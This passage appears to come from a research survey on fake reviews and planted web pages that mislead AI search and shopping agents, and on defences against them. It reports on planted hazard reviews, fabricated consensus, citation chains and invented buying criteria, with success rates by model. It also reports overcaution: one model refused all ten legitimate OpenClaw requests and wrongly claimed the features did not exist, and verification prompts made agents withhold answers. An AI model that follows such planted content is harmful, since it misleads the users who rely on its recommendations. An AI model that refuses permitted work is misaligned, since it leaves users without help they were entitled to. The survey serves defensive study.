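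Links between websites are the counterpart of a review graph, but a new site has hardly any. In *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs*, Carragher, Williams and Carley (2024) classified news sites by data about their links, without using their text, and reported an F1 of 0.96 on a standard collection. For their main dataset they excluded every site with fewer than 10,000 inbound links, a threshold that few new sites would meet. Owners can also escape a bad record by changing domains. After losing revenue to Facebook's fact-checking, the founders of the misinformation site YourNewsWire moved it to a new domain, NewsPunch, in 2019. More than half the domains on unmaintained blocklists from 2017 to 2019 were dead when Carragher and colleagues checked them.

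A search engine can use links more effectively than an agent can, because it has link data for the whole web. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) removed the links of suspected link schemes from a graph with 1.6 billion links. It identified the schemes by their lack of focus, since a site that links to both scam casinos and unreliable news is probably promoting anyone who pays. If the three child-seat sites owed their ranking to such links, removing the links would move the sites down the results before the agent searched.

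The agent can also check where planted pages send their readers. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) connects accounts on different social networks if they post the same web addresses. The method carries over to open-web pages, because an article that sells something has to name it or link to it. If all three sites link to one little-known shop, the agent has found a shared target. Three honest reviewers of a good child seat might do the same, so this is a reason to look further rather than discard the pages.

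### Articles that appear within the hour

Simultaneous publication was one of the clearest signals in the Chinese network that Tang and colleagues studied. Articles from the video platform Bilibili reappeared under the same title on Baidu's publishing platform 1,394 times, and 49% of the copies came within an hour. Across all three platforms in the study, 363 pairs of accounts shared at least five titles. The median delay between an original and its copy within these pairs was 32 minutes. It would have been 282 days if the dates had been unrelated.

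Tang and colleagues' rule for identifying member accounts had a precision and a recall of 92% on 72 hand-labelled accounts, but 65 of those accounts belonged to the network. Accepting every account would have given a precision of 90%. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. It may be good at finding members, but nobody knows how many innocent accounts it would flag on a whole platform.

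An agent would also find it hard to use this evidence while reading. Apart from Baidu's Wenxin and the Chinese search engine Metaso, the assistants mostly reached the network's articles through copies on portals and other sites. A portal's copy doesn't include the history of the account that first posted the article. To find that history, the agent would have to use the title to trace the original on a platform it hadn't searched.

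An index that someone else built in advance could solve this. Tang and colleagues recommend that assistants merge near-identical titles and copies before writing an answer, and treat a coordinated cluster as dependent evidence. The three child-seat articles would then count as one source. The next section covers how an agent can judge whether sources are independent without such an index.

### Ratings on a public ledger

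Some new markets for AI agents publish the kind of records that review platforms keep private. ERC-8004, a standard launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, lets AI agents register an identity and collect ratings from the people and agents that use them. An agent can check another agent's ratings before hiring it. A public ledger records every rating and the wallet (the blockchain account) that posted it.

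In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all the ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, more than 150,000 of them. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still do so from a new wallet. A new wallet usually needs money for the transaction fee, so they looked up who had first funded each reviewer. If wallet A was the first to fund B, and B was the first to fund C, then B and C belong to the same group.

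| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged for shared funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings that came from them | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The percentages show how many reviewers shared a source of money, not how many were confirmed fakes. A cryptocurrency exchange may send thousands of unrelated customers their first funds from one wallet, and those customers would look like a single group unless the researcher excluded that wallet.

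Some of the groups, however, are hard to explain innocently. On Base, Xiong and colleagues traced 80 reviewer wallets to one operator. Each wallet posted exactly ten ratings of 100, each for a different agent, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder posted 21,863 ratings, most of them a score of 70. When agents on that chain also had other ratings, the flagged ratings usually lowered their average. This looks more like software filling a registry with activity than like paid praise.

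The scoring rule made manipulation even easier, because the registry summarises ratings as a plain average and the standard sets practically no limit on a rating's value. Xiong and colleagues calculated that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of an agent with 1,552 ratings from 99.9 to zero. Even if the registry capped ratings at 100, the median agent would need only one more perfect rating to reach an average of 90.

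One recommendation is to limit the influence of each funder instead of each wallet, so that 80 wallets funded by one source would count as one reviewer. Any agent could apply this rule itself, because the ledger is public. A spammer could respond by funding each wallet from a different source, which takes more effort than rewording a review but is still feasible.

### Ratings from payments

A different approach is to ignore ratings and look at what customers pay for. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on x402, a system that lets software pay for online services in digital dollars. The researchers work at Circle, which issues USDC, the currency used for most of these payments. Their data covers 66 million payments over 157 days, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median payment of one cent.

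Anduin rates a provider separately for each buyer. It starts from the providers the buyer has already paid, finds other customers of those providers, and looks at where else they spend money. In one version, each of these customers adds to a new provider's score the smaller of two amounts:

- what the customer paid the new provider
- the spending it has in common with the buyer, which is the smaller of their two payments to each provider they share, added up over those providers.

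Suppose the family's agent has paid a weather service $5. Customer A has paid the weather service $3 and a new map service $10. Customer B has paid the weather service $2 and the map service $1. A adds $3 to the map service's score and B adds $1, for a total of $4.

Suppose a spammer owns the map service and creates a thousand fake customers. They can pay the map service any amount, because the spammer gets the money back. But each fake customer can add no more to the score than it has paid the weather service, which keeps the money. To reach a score of 4, the spammer has to give away at least $4, no matter how many wallets it uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that this limit holds for all three versions of their method, as long as the spammer doesn't control any provider the buyer already uses.

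In a test on 813 buyers who went on to pay a provider they had never used before, the most accurate version of Anduin ranked that provider first for 22.8% of them. A standard recommendation rule, which counts how many customers two providers share, did about as well, at 23.2%, but was much cheaper to attack. Taking first place for all 813 buyers would cost a spammer $358 under the standard rule and $8,259 under Anduin, or 20% of everything those buyers had spent.

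That protection is proportional to a buyer's spending, so small buyers get little of it. Reaching the 79 biggest spenders would cost $5,490, but adding the other 734 would cost less than $4 each, which a dishonest tour company would willingly pay for a booking.

The method also can't give a new buyer any ratings, or rate a new provider that none of the connected customers has paid. Only 3,656 of the 136,646 buyers in the snapshot paid anyone in the following 30 days, so most of them would have had little use for a rating. The test measured whether Anduin could predict a buyer's next choice, not whether the choice was good.

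A family that books one jeep tour a year is close to the worst case for Anduin. But a large booking site could apply the same idea to its own customers, since it knows which companies they have paid. It would have to count only money a reviewer has spent with companies other than the one being promoted, because a company can book its own tours.

### What platforms could share

On ordinary review sites, the strongest evidence remains in private logs. Zendel and colleagues suggest that the account histories and reviewer networks that platforms already analyse could help agents more than the text of a page. A platform would not have to release the logs themselves. It could attach a few fields to each review:

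- whether the author bought the product or took the tour
- the account's age and number of reviews, in broad bands
- a group label, identical for all reviews from accounts that the platform believes are connected
- a risk score that combines all of its evidence.

This would help most with the forty accounts and twelve hotels. The agent might see only one review from the group, but the score would reflect the group's activity at all twelve hotels. The group label would let the agent count several connected reviews as one. For the four new accounts, the score could include missing bookings or a shared phone. The score would add little for the single forum comment, because the platform has only the account's record. For the three websites, a search engine would have to supply the score. Agents that work from snippets would also need search engines to pass on the platforms' scores.

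Yelp's "not recommended" label is already a crude public score. A numerical score would be just as ambiguous unless the platform said how much of it reflected suspicion and how much reflected a lack of information.

Privacy is one objection to publishing scores. A score reveals less than a list of devices and locations, but it still makes suspicion of a particular account public, and an honest reviewer may have no way to answer it. Tang and colleagues withheld the identities of the accounts in their network because they had inferred the coordination without observing it directly. That protects people flagged by mistake, but it also prevents an agent's developer from using the published data as a blocklist. A platform could reduce the harm by giving scores only to registered agent developers, or by reporting only the share of high-risk reviews on a page, which would warn the agent without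 identifying the reviews to ignore.

The other objection is that spammers would use the scores to improve their fakes, by posting a review, reading its score, changing something and trying again. The Chinese network shows how quickly the text can change. In March 2026, a national television broadcast exposed the use of ranked lists to manipulate AI assistants. Rankings fell from 50% of the network's articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. One bicycle brand's campaign switched formats within days in early September, when 71 of 80 articles were no longer rankings. Tang and colleagues can't show that the broadcast caused either change.

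The accounts changed much less than the articles. Of the 27 accounts that posted the bicycle brand's new articles, 16 had posted its rankings the month before. This suggests that a score based on accounts would be harder to game than one based on wording, although the network had little reason to hide its accounts before anyone published a method for finding them.

Delaying the score would slow a spammer's experiments. Software could try 20 versions of a review in an afternoon if scores appeared at once. If each score took two weeks to appear, 20 attempts in a row would take 40 weeks. A spammer with many accounts could run the attempts in parallel, but would risk exposing all of them. Showing scores in broad bands, such as low, medium and high, would also give spammers less information than exact numbers. With the delay, however, new reviews would have no score for two weeks, and an agent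 would have to decide how far to trust them without one.

Agent developers would also need a way to check the scores, since a platform might score its advertisers too leniently. Tang and colleagues began their study by ordering two articles about a fictitious company from a promotion service, which gave them two placements they knew were paid for. With the platform's consent, an auditor could order reviews in the same way and see what scores they received.

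## Requiring independent sources before an agent acts on a claim

Group detectors check whether accounts are independent. An agent without an index of connected accounts can still apply this principle by counting the independent sources behind a claim instead of the number of times the claim appears.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines independence in a rubric for grading search agents. Two sources are independent if their evidence was gathered separately, such as through different interviews, measurements or first-hand reports. An article that only summarises others adds no independent source. Two customers who each complain about their own jeep tour therefore count as two sources, but three travel blogs that repeat one customer's complaint count as one.

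### The effective number of sources

Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose n reviewers estimate the same thing, such as how long a tour really lasts, and their errors have the same variance σ² and an average correlation of r. The variance of their average estimate is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If the reviewers were independent, it would be σ²/n. The correlated reviews are therefore worth as much as

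n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones, a formula that Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit to earlier work by Clemen and Winkler. Ten reviews count as ten if r = 0. If r = 0.8, they count as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.8) = 1.22.

| Reviews | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.18 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.22 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.25 | 1 |

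The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.8 a spammer gains almost nothing by posting 100 reviews instead of four. The formula is exact for normally distributed errors but approximate for yes-or-no claims, such as whether a certification has lapsed. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for a simple yes-or-no case. At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source were worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

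Finding r is a bigger problem than that error. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) warns that the formula does not directly apply when the correlation is unknown, and an agent that reads ten reviews doesn't know it. The value of r is 1 if one person wrote all ten, but it may be close to 0 if ten customers wrote them, even if they all used the same stock phrases.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that the text of reports cannot generally show whether they are independent, because identical reports can come from one source or from several. In an experiment, language-model agents extracted information from invented documents, and a method that treated every report as independent estimated a range for the true value. The range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. Grouping similar reports was a poor remedy, because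 changing how the reports looked altered the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by only 0.04.

A source's record can give better evidence. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes a method that finds blocs of AI agents whose answers are correlated and gives their votes less weight. It also cites earlier work that detected copying between websites from the false values they shared. Honest sites agree on many true facts but are unlikely to make the same unusual mistakes unless one copied the other. Both methods need many answers from each source, so they don't work on an account with one review.

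### Copies that look like confirmations

Models do not reliably make this adjustment themselves. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) gave four language models news reports containing lies about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. The table shows how many of the 80 lies each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
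|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| The same, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three different wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted many more lies when copies appeared under several outlets' names, even when a note explained that all the copies came from one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, but real pages rarely include one. Gemini accepted every lie that appeared in three different wordings, which a spammer can produce in seconds.

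These are small or fairly old models. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones and found that an instruction to count each source once can make their estimates less accurate. Each problem contained six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt included how closely the errors of reports from the same source were related. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. But when the errors were independent, they ignored four useful reports out of six as a result, and their probability estimates went from nearly exact to typically about 21 percentage points off. The instruction also made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate in that case, but more accurate when reports from the same source were pure copies.

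An agent that counted each review site as one source would make the same mistake, because reviews from 100 honest customers on one site provide far more evidence than a review from one customer.

Removing copies before the model reads them avoids relying on its judgement. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. This cut the share of lies that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% for straight copies and 14% for reworded ones, but the share was still 34% when the rewriter also invented new details. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. Metales and colleagues say that sources which collude without copying one another remain an open problem, which includes fake reviewers who each invent their own visit.

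### A corroboration rule for safety claims

Zendel and colleagues tested a narrower rule against their fake hazard reviews. They added an instruction to the agent's system prompt, the standing text that a developer places before every request. It covers claims about accidents, injuries, illness, negligence, licences and insurance, and it works in three steps:

1. Treat such a claim as unverified if few of the sources make it, or if the accounts behind it tell much the same story, in similar words or at about the same time.
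2. Before ruling out a company on safety grounds, find support for the claim from sources outside that group of accounts.
3. If there is none, mention the claim as unverified and keep judging the company on its merits.

The researchers ran 150 requests on each of three models, covering jeep tours, taxis and historical tours, with and without the instruction.

| Model | Attack success without the rule | Attack success with the rule | Answers that ruled out a genuine company, with the rule |
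|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 64.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 88.0% | 8.7% | 11.3% |
| All three | 68.4% | 3.6% | 4.0% |

The agents still mentioned the hazard in 98.4% of answers, so they had read the planted reviews but no longer acted on them. This is a large effect for a few lines of text and no retraining.

However, the attacker did not adapt to the rule. The planted reviews made up about a quarter of each page and followed the same four-part structure, a similarity the rule tells the agent to look for. The experiment did not test whether the agents relied on that similarity or on the claim's share of the page. An attacker who knew the rule could use more accounts, more sites and more varied stories. The rule also does not cover false endorsements or comparisons of service, which can work just as well as false reports of a hazard.

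Even so, the rule may force an attacker to run a larger campaign. Suppose an agent ignores any hazard that appears in less than 20% of a page's reviews. Against a company with 116 honest reviews, the attacker would need 29 fake ones instead of four. That would give the platform's group detector 406 pairs of accounts to compare instead of six. A company with eight honest reviews gets much less protection, because two fakes would be enough. Honest warnings have to pass the same test, a drawback the next section considers.

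### Agreement made to order

An attacker can also fake corroborating sources. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test called SearchGEO and ran it on 13 models. The test has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for 308 cases per model. The attacks replaced one to three of the top search results with pages promoting a chosen brand.

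Three of the attacks imitated trustworthy evidence. The first used a single page that appeared to come from an institution. The second used three pages, such as an institutional page, a news article and a forum post, that all supported the brand without mentioning each other. The third used a citation chain, in which a review cited the institution and a forum post cited both. For five of the models, the table gives the share of answers that recommended the brand. It also gives the average for all 13.

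| Model | One forged authority | Three agreeing pages | Citation chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of 13 models | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

Commands hidden in a page's code worked only 0.3% of the time. On most models, the citation chain worked at least as well as the three agreeing pages, even though its links showed that the later pages relied on the first.

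Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages on Gemini 3 Flash. The fabricated consensus succeeded 39%, 55% and 77% of the time with one, two and three distinct pages. Neither repeating the same institutional page up to three times nor changing the position of the planted pages in the results made much difference. Giving a claim more weight when more pages support it would be sensible if the pages were independent, but one attacker had written all three, so the effective number of sources was 1.

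The result for repetition comes from one model and may not hold for others. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that models prefer some types of source to others, but that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse the preference. Metales and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the difference. Copies from one outlet did not sway Llama 3.2, but the same copies from three outlets did, so repetition may work best when it looks like agreement between separate sources.

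Chen and colleagues also tried a defensive prompt that told agents to examine sources, cross-check claims and watch for injected commands. It lowered attack success from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. These reductions are much smaller than the one Zendel and colleagues achieved, probably in part because an agent that cross-checks a claim across three pages that agree will find it confirmed.

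Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test without a special prompt. It often described the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answer on the others. But the same caution caused failures in a separate test on add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. Even with no planted content, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten requests, and in eight it said that OpenClaw, or a legitimate way to add the feature, did not exist.

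### Recognising, checking and correcting

An agent that looks for corroboration may fail to recognise that the evidence is weak, recognise this but not check, or check and still recommend the product. Bi and colleagues measured these failures separately in tests with invented brands. They planted pages with direct claims, claims within a guide or review, or apparent corroboration such as ratings, certifications, test reports and customer feedback. They kept the number of planted pages the same.

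Agents were much worse at identifying unverifiable or falsely independent evidence as it became more elaborate. A language model scored how well each agent did this from 0 to 2. Without a warning in the prompt, the average score across ten models was 1.02 for direct claims and 0.33 for apparent corroboration.

An agent counted as checking only if it searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a new page that the attacker had not planted. Without the warning, only about 2% of runs met this standard. The table shows the results with the warning, among runs in which the agent had seen a planted claim.

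| | Direct claim | Within a guide or review | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checked the claim | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.2% |
| Final answer favoured the invented brand | 28.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Agent dropped the brand, after first accepting it and then checking | 9 of 11 runs | 6 of 9 runs | 2 of 3 runs |

Agents checked equally often at all three levels, yet they endorsed more invented brands when the evidence looked better. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. Even with the warning, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the brand in 33.3% of runs with apparent corroboration, about twice as often as with direct claims. Agents rarely accepted a brand and then went back to check it, so the last row of the table covers too few runs to show whether correction also became harder.

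Checking may also reveal little, because honest pages don't mention an invented brand and so usually don't contradict the attacker's pages. The agent has to treat the lack of independent mentions as a reason for doubt. Even so, two models endorsed fewer invented brands when they could keep searching than when they answered from a single set of results, although they barely got better at recognizing bad evidence.

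### An invented buying criterion

Luo and colleagues designed an attack, which they call agenda seeding, that changes how an agent compares products. A planted buying guide recommends the same products as everyone else, but adds that most reviews overlook an important measurement, which the attacker has made up. Other planted pages report that the attacker's product leads on that measurement.

The researchers invented five products in each of 20 categories and scored them on four ordinary criteria. In each category, the correct answer was the product that led on three criteria, and the attacker's product ranked third. A language model wrote 18 honest pages per category, and a sparse version kept six. The agent began with three searches, read the results, and chose new searches for two more rounds before recommending a product.

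Each attack used three new pages on three websites. In the invented-criterion attack, the guide never mentioned the attacker's product, and a laboratory report and a technical explainer supplied the favourable measurements. The other attacks used three pages of direct praise, with or without a sentence telling AI assistants to rank the product first.

In one run about portable power stations, the guide introduced a "Transient Load Stability Index". The agent, running on Kimi K3, read about the index in the first round and searched for it by name in the second. The search returned the laboratory report, and the agent recommended the attacker's power station, which wasn't the best on any of the four real criteria.

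| Attack | Attacker's product chosen, 18 honest pages | Attacker's product chosen, 6 honest pages | Correct product chosen, 18 pages | Correct product chosen, 6 pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Direct praise | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Praise and a command | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Invented criterion | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

Agents searched for the invented criterion in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and 88% with six. Influencing later searches in this way made the attack stronger but was not essential. When Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could search only once, with 18 honest pages, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2%. With six honest pages, most agents found the pages about the criterion in the first round, before they could search for it by name.

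The models also differed in how they used the criterion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mentioned it in every report, but it rarely determined the ranking. DeepSeek chose the attacker's product in 2.5% of runs with 18 honest pages and 7.5% of runs with six, compared with 22.5% and 47.5% for Qwen3.8 Flash. The test used a small artificial web and a simple keyword search, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it would succeed against a commercial agent.

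### Four defences against the invented criterion

Luo and colleagues tried four defences, each at a different point in the agent's work:

- **Injection detection** discarded pages with commands to an AI system.
- **Query anchoring** discarded new searches whose meaning was too far from the user's question.
- **Verification prompting** told the agent to cross-check sources, distrust measurements that few sources reported, and draw conclusions only from claims with several independent sources.
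- **Provenance tagging** checked whether a named concept behind a new search had appeared on only one website. If so, it labelled the pages found through that search as having a single origin, and told the agent not to let them decide the answer.

The table combines the results for Qwen3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 160 runs per cell. In the two-site attack, a second website also introduced the criterion.

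| Defence | Correct without an attack | Attacker's product chosen | Correct under attack | Attacker's product chosen, two-site attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | 18.8% |
| Injection detection | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% | Not tested |
| Query anchoring | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% | Not tested |
| Verification prompting | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% | 6.9% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 17.5% |

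Injection detection stopped the commands, but the invented-criterion pages contained nothing for it to detect. It also increased the agent's token use by 69%. Query anchoring removed 39% of the searches for the criterion and 9% of ordinary searches. It did not change how often the attacker won, partly because agents often found the relevant pages without those searches.

Verification prompting more than halved the attack's success rate, and on Kimi K3 reduced it from 30% to zero in 20 runs. But it made agents too cautious. In the 160 runs with an attack, the attacker won 18 fewer times, but agents also gave 11 fewer correct answers. They made no recommendation in 22.5% of these runs and in 12.5% of runs without an attack. Zendel and colleagues' rule may prevent fewer correct answers because it applies only to safety claims, but their experiment did not measure whether the agent chose the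 best company.

Provenance tagging kept every answer correct when there was no attack. It helped only a little against attacks because it took effect in only 21% of attacked runs. Agents often found the pages about the criterion through an ordinary search, which the method does not tag. The method also counts websites without checking who runs them, so an attacker could make the concept seem independently known by adding a second site. With that site added, the remaining benefit was too small to distinguish from chance.

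### When honest sources outvote the attacker

These studies seem to conflict on whether a majority of honest sources protects an agent. In Luo and colleagues' test, agents read the pages of direct praise in every run and almost always cited them, but still chose the product that most sources preferred. In Zendel and colleagues' test, four false hazard reviews among 120 usually outweighed the rest.

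This is probably because a majority can outvote only a claim that it contradicts. Honest pages already compare the products, so many of them contradict a page that calls the third-best product the best. Almost none contradict a false report that a certification has lapsed. A hundred customers may write that the guide was friendly and the views were good, but few of them would have checked the company's papers, so the vote on the certification is four to nothing in favor of the false report. An invented criterion also goes uncontradicted, because only the attacker's pages mention it.

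A planted claim that honest sources don't address still has to be important enough to override the other evidence. A safety hazard disqualifies a company however good its other reviews are, and a measurement that supposedly predicts long-term satisfaction can outweigh several ordinary criteria. The accusations of unethical conduct that Zendel and colleagues planted rarely worked, although most honest reviews presumably didn't address them.

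An agent should therefore count sources separately for each claim that decides its choice, and count only those in a position to know, such as a licensing register or a customer who asked to see the certificate. For a new criterion, it also needs independent evidence that the criterion matters, because ten laboratory reports that one product leads on an index don't show that the index is important.

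### Voting with a guarantee

An agent can have some protection even if it cannot tell which pages are false. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a method for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from documents found by a search. Normally the model reads all the documents together, so one false page can affect how it interprets the rest. RobustRAG separates the documents into small groups, asks the model for an answer from each group alone, and combines the answers.

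An agent choosing from a fixed list of answers can use a majority vote. Suppose it reads ten pages one at a time and at most one is malicious. If the nine honest pages produce five votes for one jeep company, three for a second and one for a third, the malicious page can raise the second company only to four, so the first company wins whatever the attacker writes. In general, the result is certain if the winner's lead among the honest pages is larger than the number of malicious pages. If two pages were malicious and the eight honest ones split five to three, the attacker could force a tie, so the result would no longer be guaranteed.

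For open questions, RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It keeps only keywords that appear in at least min(αn, β) answers, where n is the number of groups that produced an answer and the developer sets α and β. With ten answers, α = 0.3 and β = 4, a keyword must appear in at least three answers. A keyword counts only once per answer, so one malicious page can't get an invented name past the threshold. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without reading the pages again.

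On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for the ordinary method. It could guarantee a correct answer to 38% of the questions against any attack within the limit, while the ordinary method could guarantee none. The tests used models from 2023 and mostly assumed one malicious passage among ten.

RobustRAG's guarantee requires useful honest pages to outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues consider this realistic for web search because an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. This may be true of a search for jeep tours, but not of a search for a criterion the attacker invented, because the attacker wrote every page about it. Luo and colleagues note that the guarantee covers only a single round of retrieval, and they call for methods that extend it to a whole research process.

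Reading reviews separately would probably stop four false hazard reviews from deciding a vote among 120, but it would also make it harder for four honest warnings to do so.

The limit on malicious pages is a limit on how many votes one attacker can cast. Suppose the agent finds ten pages about child seats, and one owner controls three of them. Of the other seven, four support one answer, two support a second, and one supports a third. The leading answer is two votes ahead, so the owner's three votes could change the result. If shared advertising codes or a platform's group label reveal the connection, the agent can count the three pages as one vote, which is too few to overturn a two-vote lead.

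## What a filter's mistakes cost when an agent is the reader

RobustRAG's vote and the corroboration rule both work best when few planted reviews reach the agent, so their performance depends heavily on how many the review platform has already removed. A platform's filter can keep star ratings roughly accurate and still leave many fakes for an agent to read.

### The fakes that get through

Suppose a site has 1,000 reviews, 10% of them fake, and its filter has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The assumed recall is about twice FraudSquad's on Yelp hotels. The filter removes 80 of the 100 fakes and 45 of the 900 genuine reviews. Of the 875 reviews that remain, 20 are fake, or about 2.3%.

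Those 20 fakes hardly affect a star average. If the genuine reviews average 4.0 stars and every fake gives five, the filter lowers the site's average from 4.10 to 4.02. If every fake gives one star, the filter raises the average from 3.70 to 3.93.

An agent, however, reads individual reviews. If the surviving fakes fall on pages independently, the chance that a page of 50 reviews has at least one is

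1 − (1 − 20/875)^50 ≈ 0.69.

An agent that compares three companies by reading 50 reviews of each has a 97% chance of reading at least one fake. To cut the chance for a single page to 5%, the filter would need to catch about 99% of fakes.

An agent's chance of being misled by a fake is much lower than its 69% chance of reading one, because many of the fakes that get past the filter probably just praise the company they are about. According to Tripadvisor (2025), businesses boosting their own listings accounted for 54% of review fraud on its site in 2024. In tests by Zendel and colleagues, reviews that only praised the target rarely swayed agents. The dangerous fakes make a serious claim that no honest review contradicts, such as that a certification has lapsed. Recall for these could be much lower than the overall 80%, especially if they come from new accounts with one review each.

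A successful attack is also hard to spot in the agent's answer. Zhang and colleagues compared reports that named a planted target with clean reports on the same questions. The average similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means the same meaning. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic averaged 0.72 to 0.80. Reports on the same question should be more alike anyway, so this comparison tends to overstate how well the attack is hidden, but a family would still see an ordinary report with one extra name.

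### Catching a group whole

Suppose an attacker plants four reviews, which was usually enough on a page of 120. A filter that judges each review independently, with 80% recall, removes all four only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the time. A group detector with the same recall, which catches either all four or none, removes them all 80% of the time. To match that, the one-by-one filter would need a recall of about 95%.

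Both filters remove an average of 3.2 of the four reviews, so which is better depends on how many the attacker needs to get through. The table shows the chance that enough do.

| Surviving reviews needed to sway the agent | Filter judges each review | Filter catches or misses the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 20% |

Detecting fake reviews as whole groups is a large advantage if one surviving review can sway the agent, but a disadvantage if the attacker needs three or four to survive. One planted comment was often enough to get a product named in a research report, but nobody has tested whether a single false hazard review on a long page can sway an agent. In practice, a group detector should also have higher recall because it has more evidence.

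Grouping also lowers the 69% figure. If the 20 surviving fakes were five intact groups of four, each on its own page, only about 29% of pages would contain a fake. But an agent that opened one of those pages would find four fakes.

### What platforms report

The agency Seer Interactive examined 804,491 AI-generated answers about 1,926 brands in research for Trustpilot. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) reports that the answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. Trustpilot's filter therefore already affects what many assistants tell people. Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, up from 4.5 million in 2024, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026).

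Google's latest figures for Maps are in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026). Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* is vaguer, reporting "hundreds of millions" of suspected fake reviews blocked in 2025. Amazon put the 2024 number at more than 275 million.

| Platform and year | Reviews submitted | Removed or blocked | Share | What the number covers |
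|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot, 2025 | 70 million | 7.8 million | 11% | Fakes, 91% of them detected by software |
| Tripadvisor, 2024 | 31.1 million | 2.7 million | 9% | Fraudulent reviews |
| Yelp, 2025 | 22 million | 2.4 million | 11% | Anything that staff removed, including reviews from closed accounts |
| Google Maps, 2025 | About 1.3 billion | 292 million | 23% | Anything that broke the rules |
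| Amazon, 2025 | Not published | Hundreds of millions | Unknown | Suspected fakes, blocked before customers saw them |

The Google total is correct only if the 292 million are separate from the billion reviews Google published. The platforms count different things, so their shares are not comparable. Tripadvisor also removed 214,000 reviews in 2024 for being AI-generated, and some of those may have been honest.

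Tripadvisor comes closest to reporting how much it stops before publication. Its software rejected 7.3% of submissions and sent another 4.9% to moderators. Some submissions may have been rejected for reasons other than fraud, so dividing rejections by the number of fraudulent reviews would not give the share of fakes stopped before publication.

### Why removals do not reveal recall

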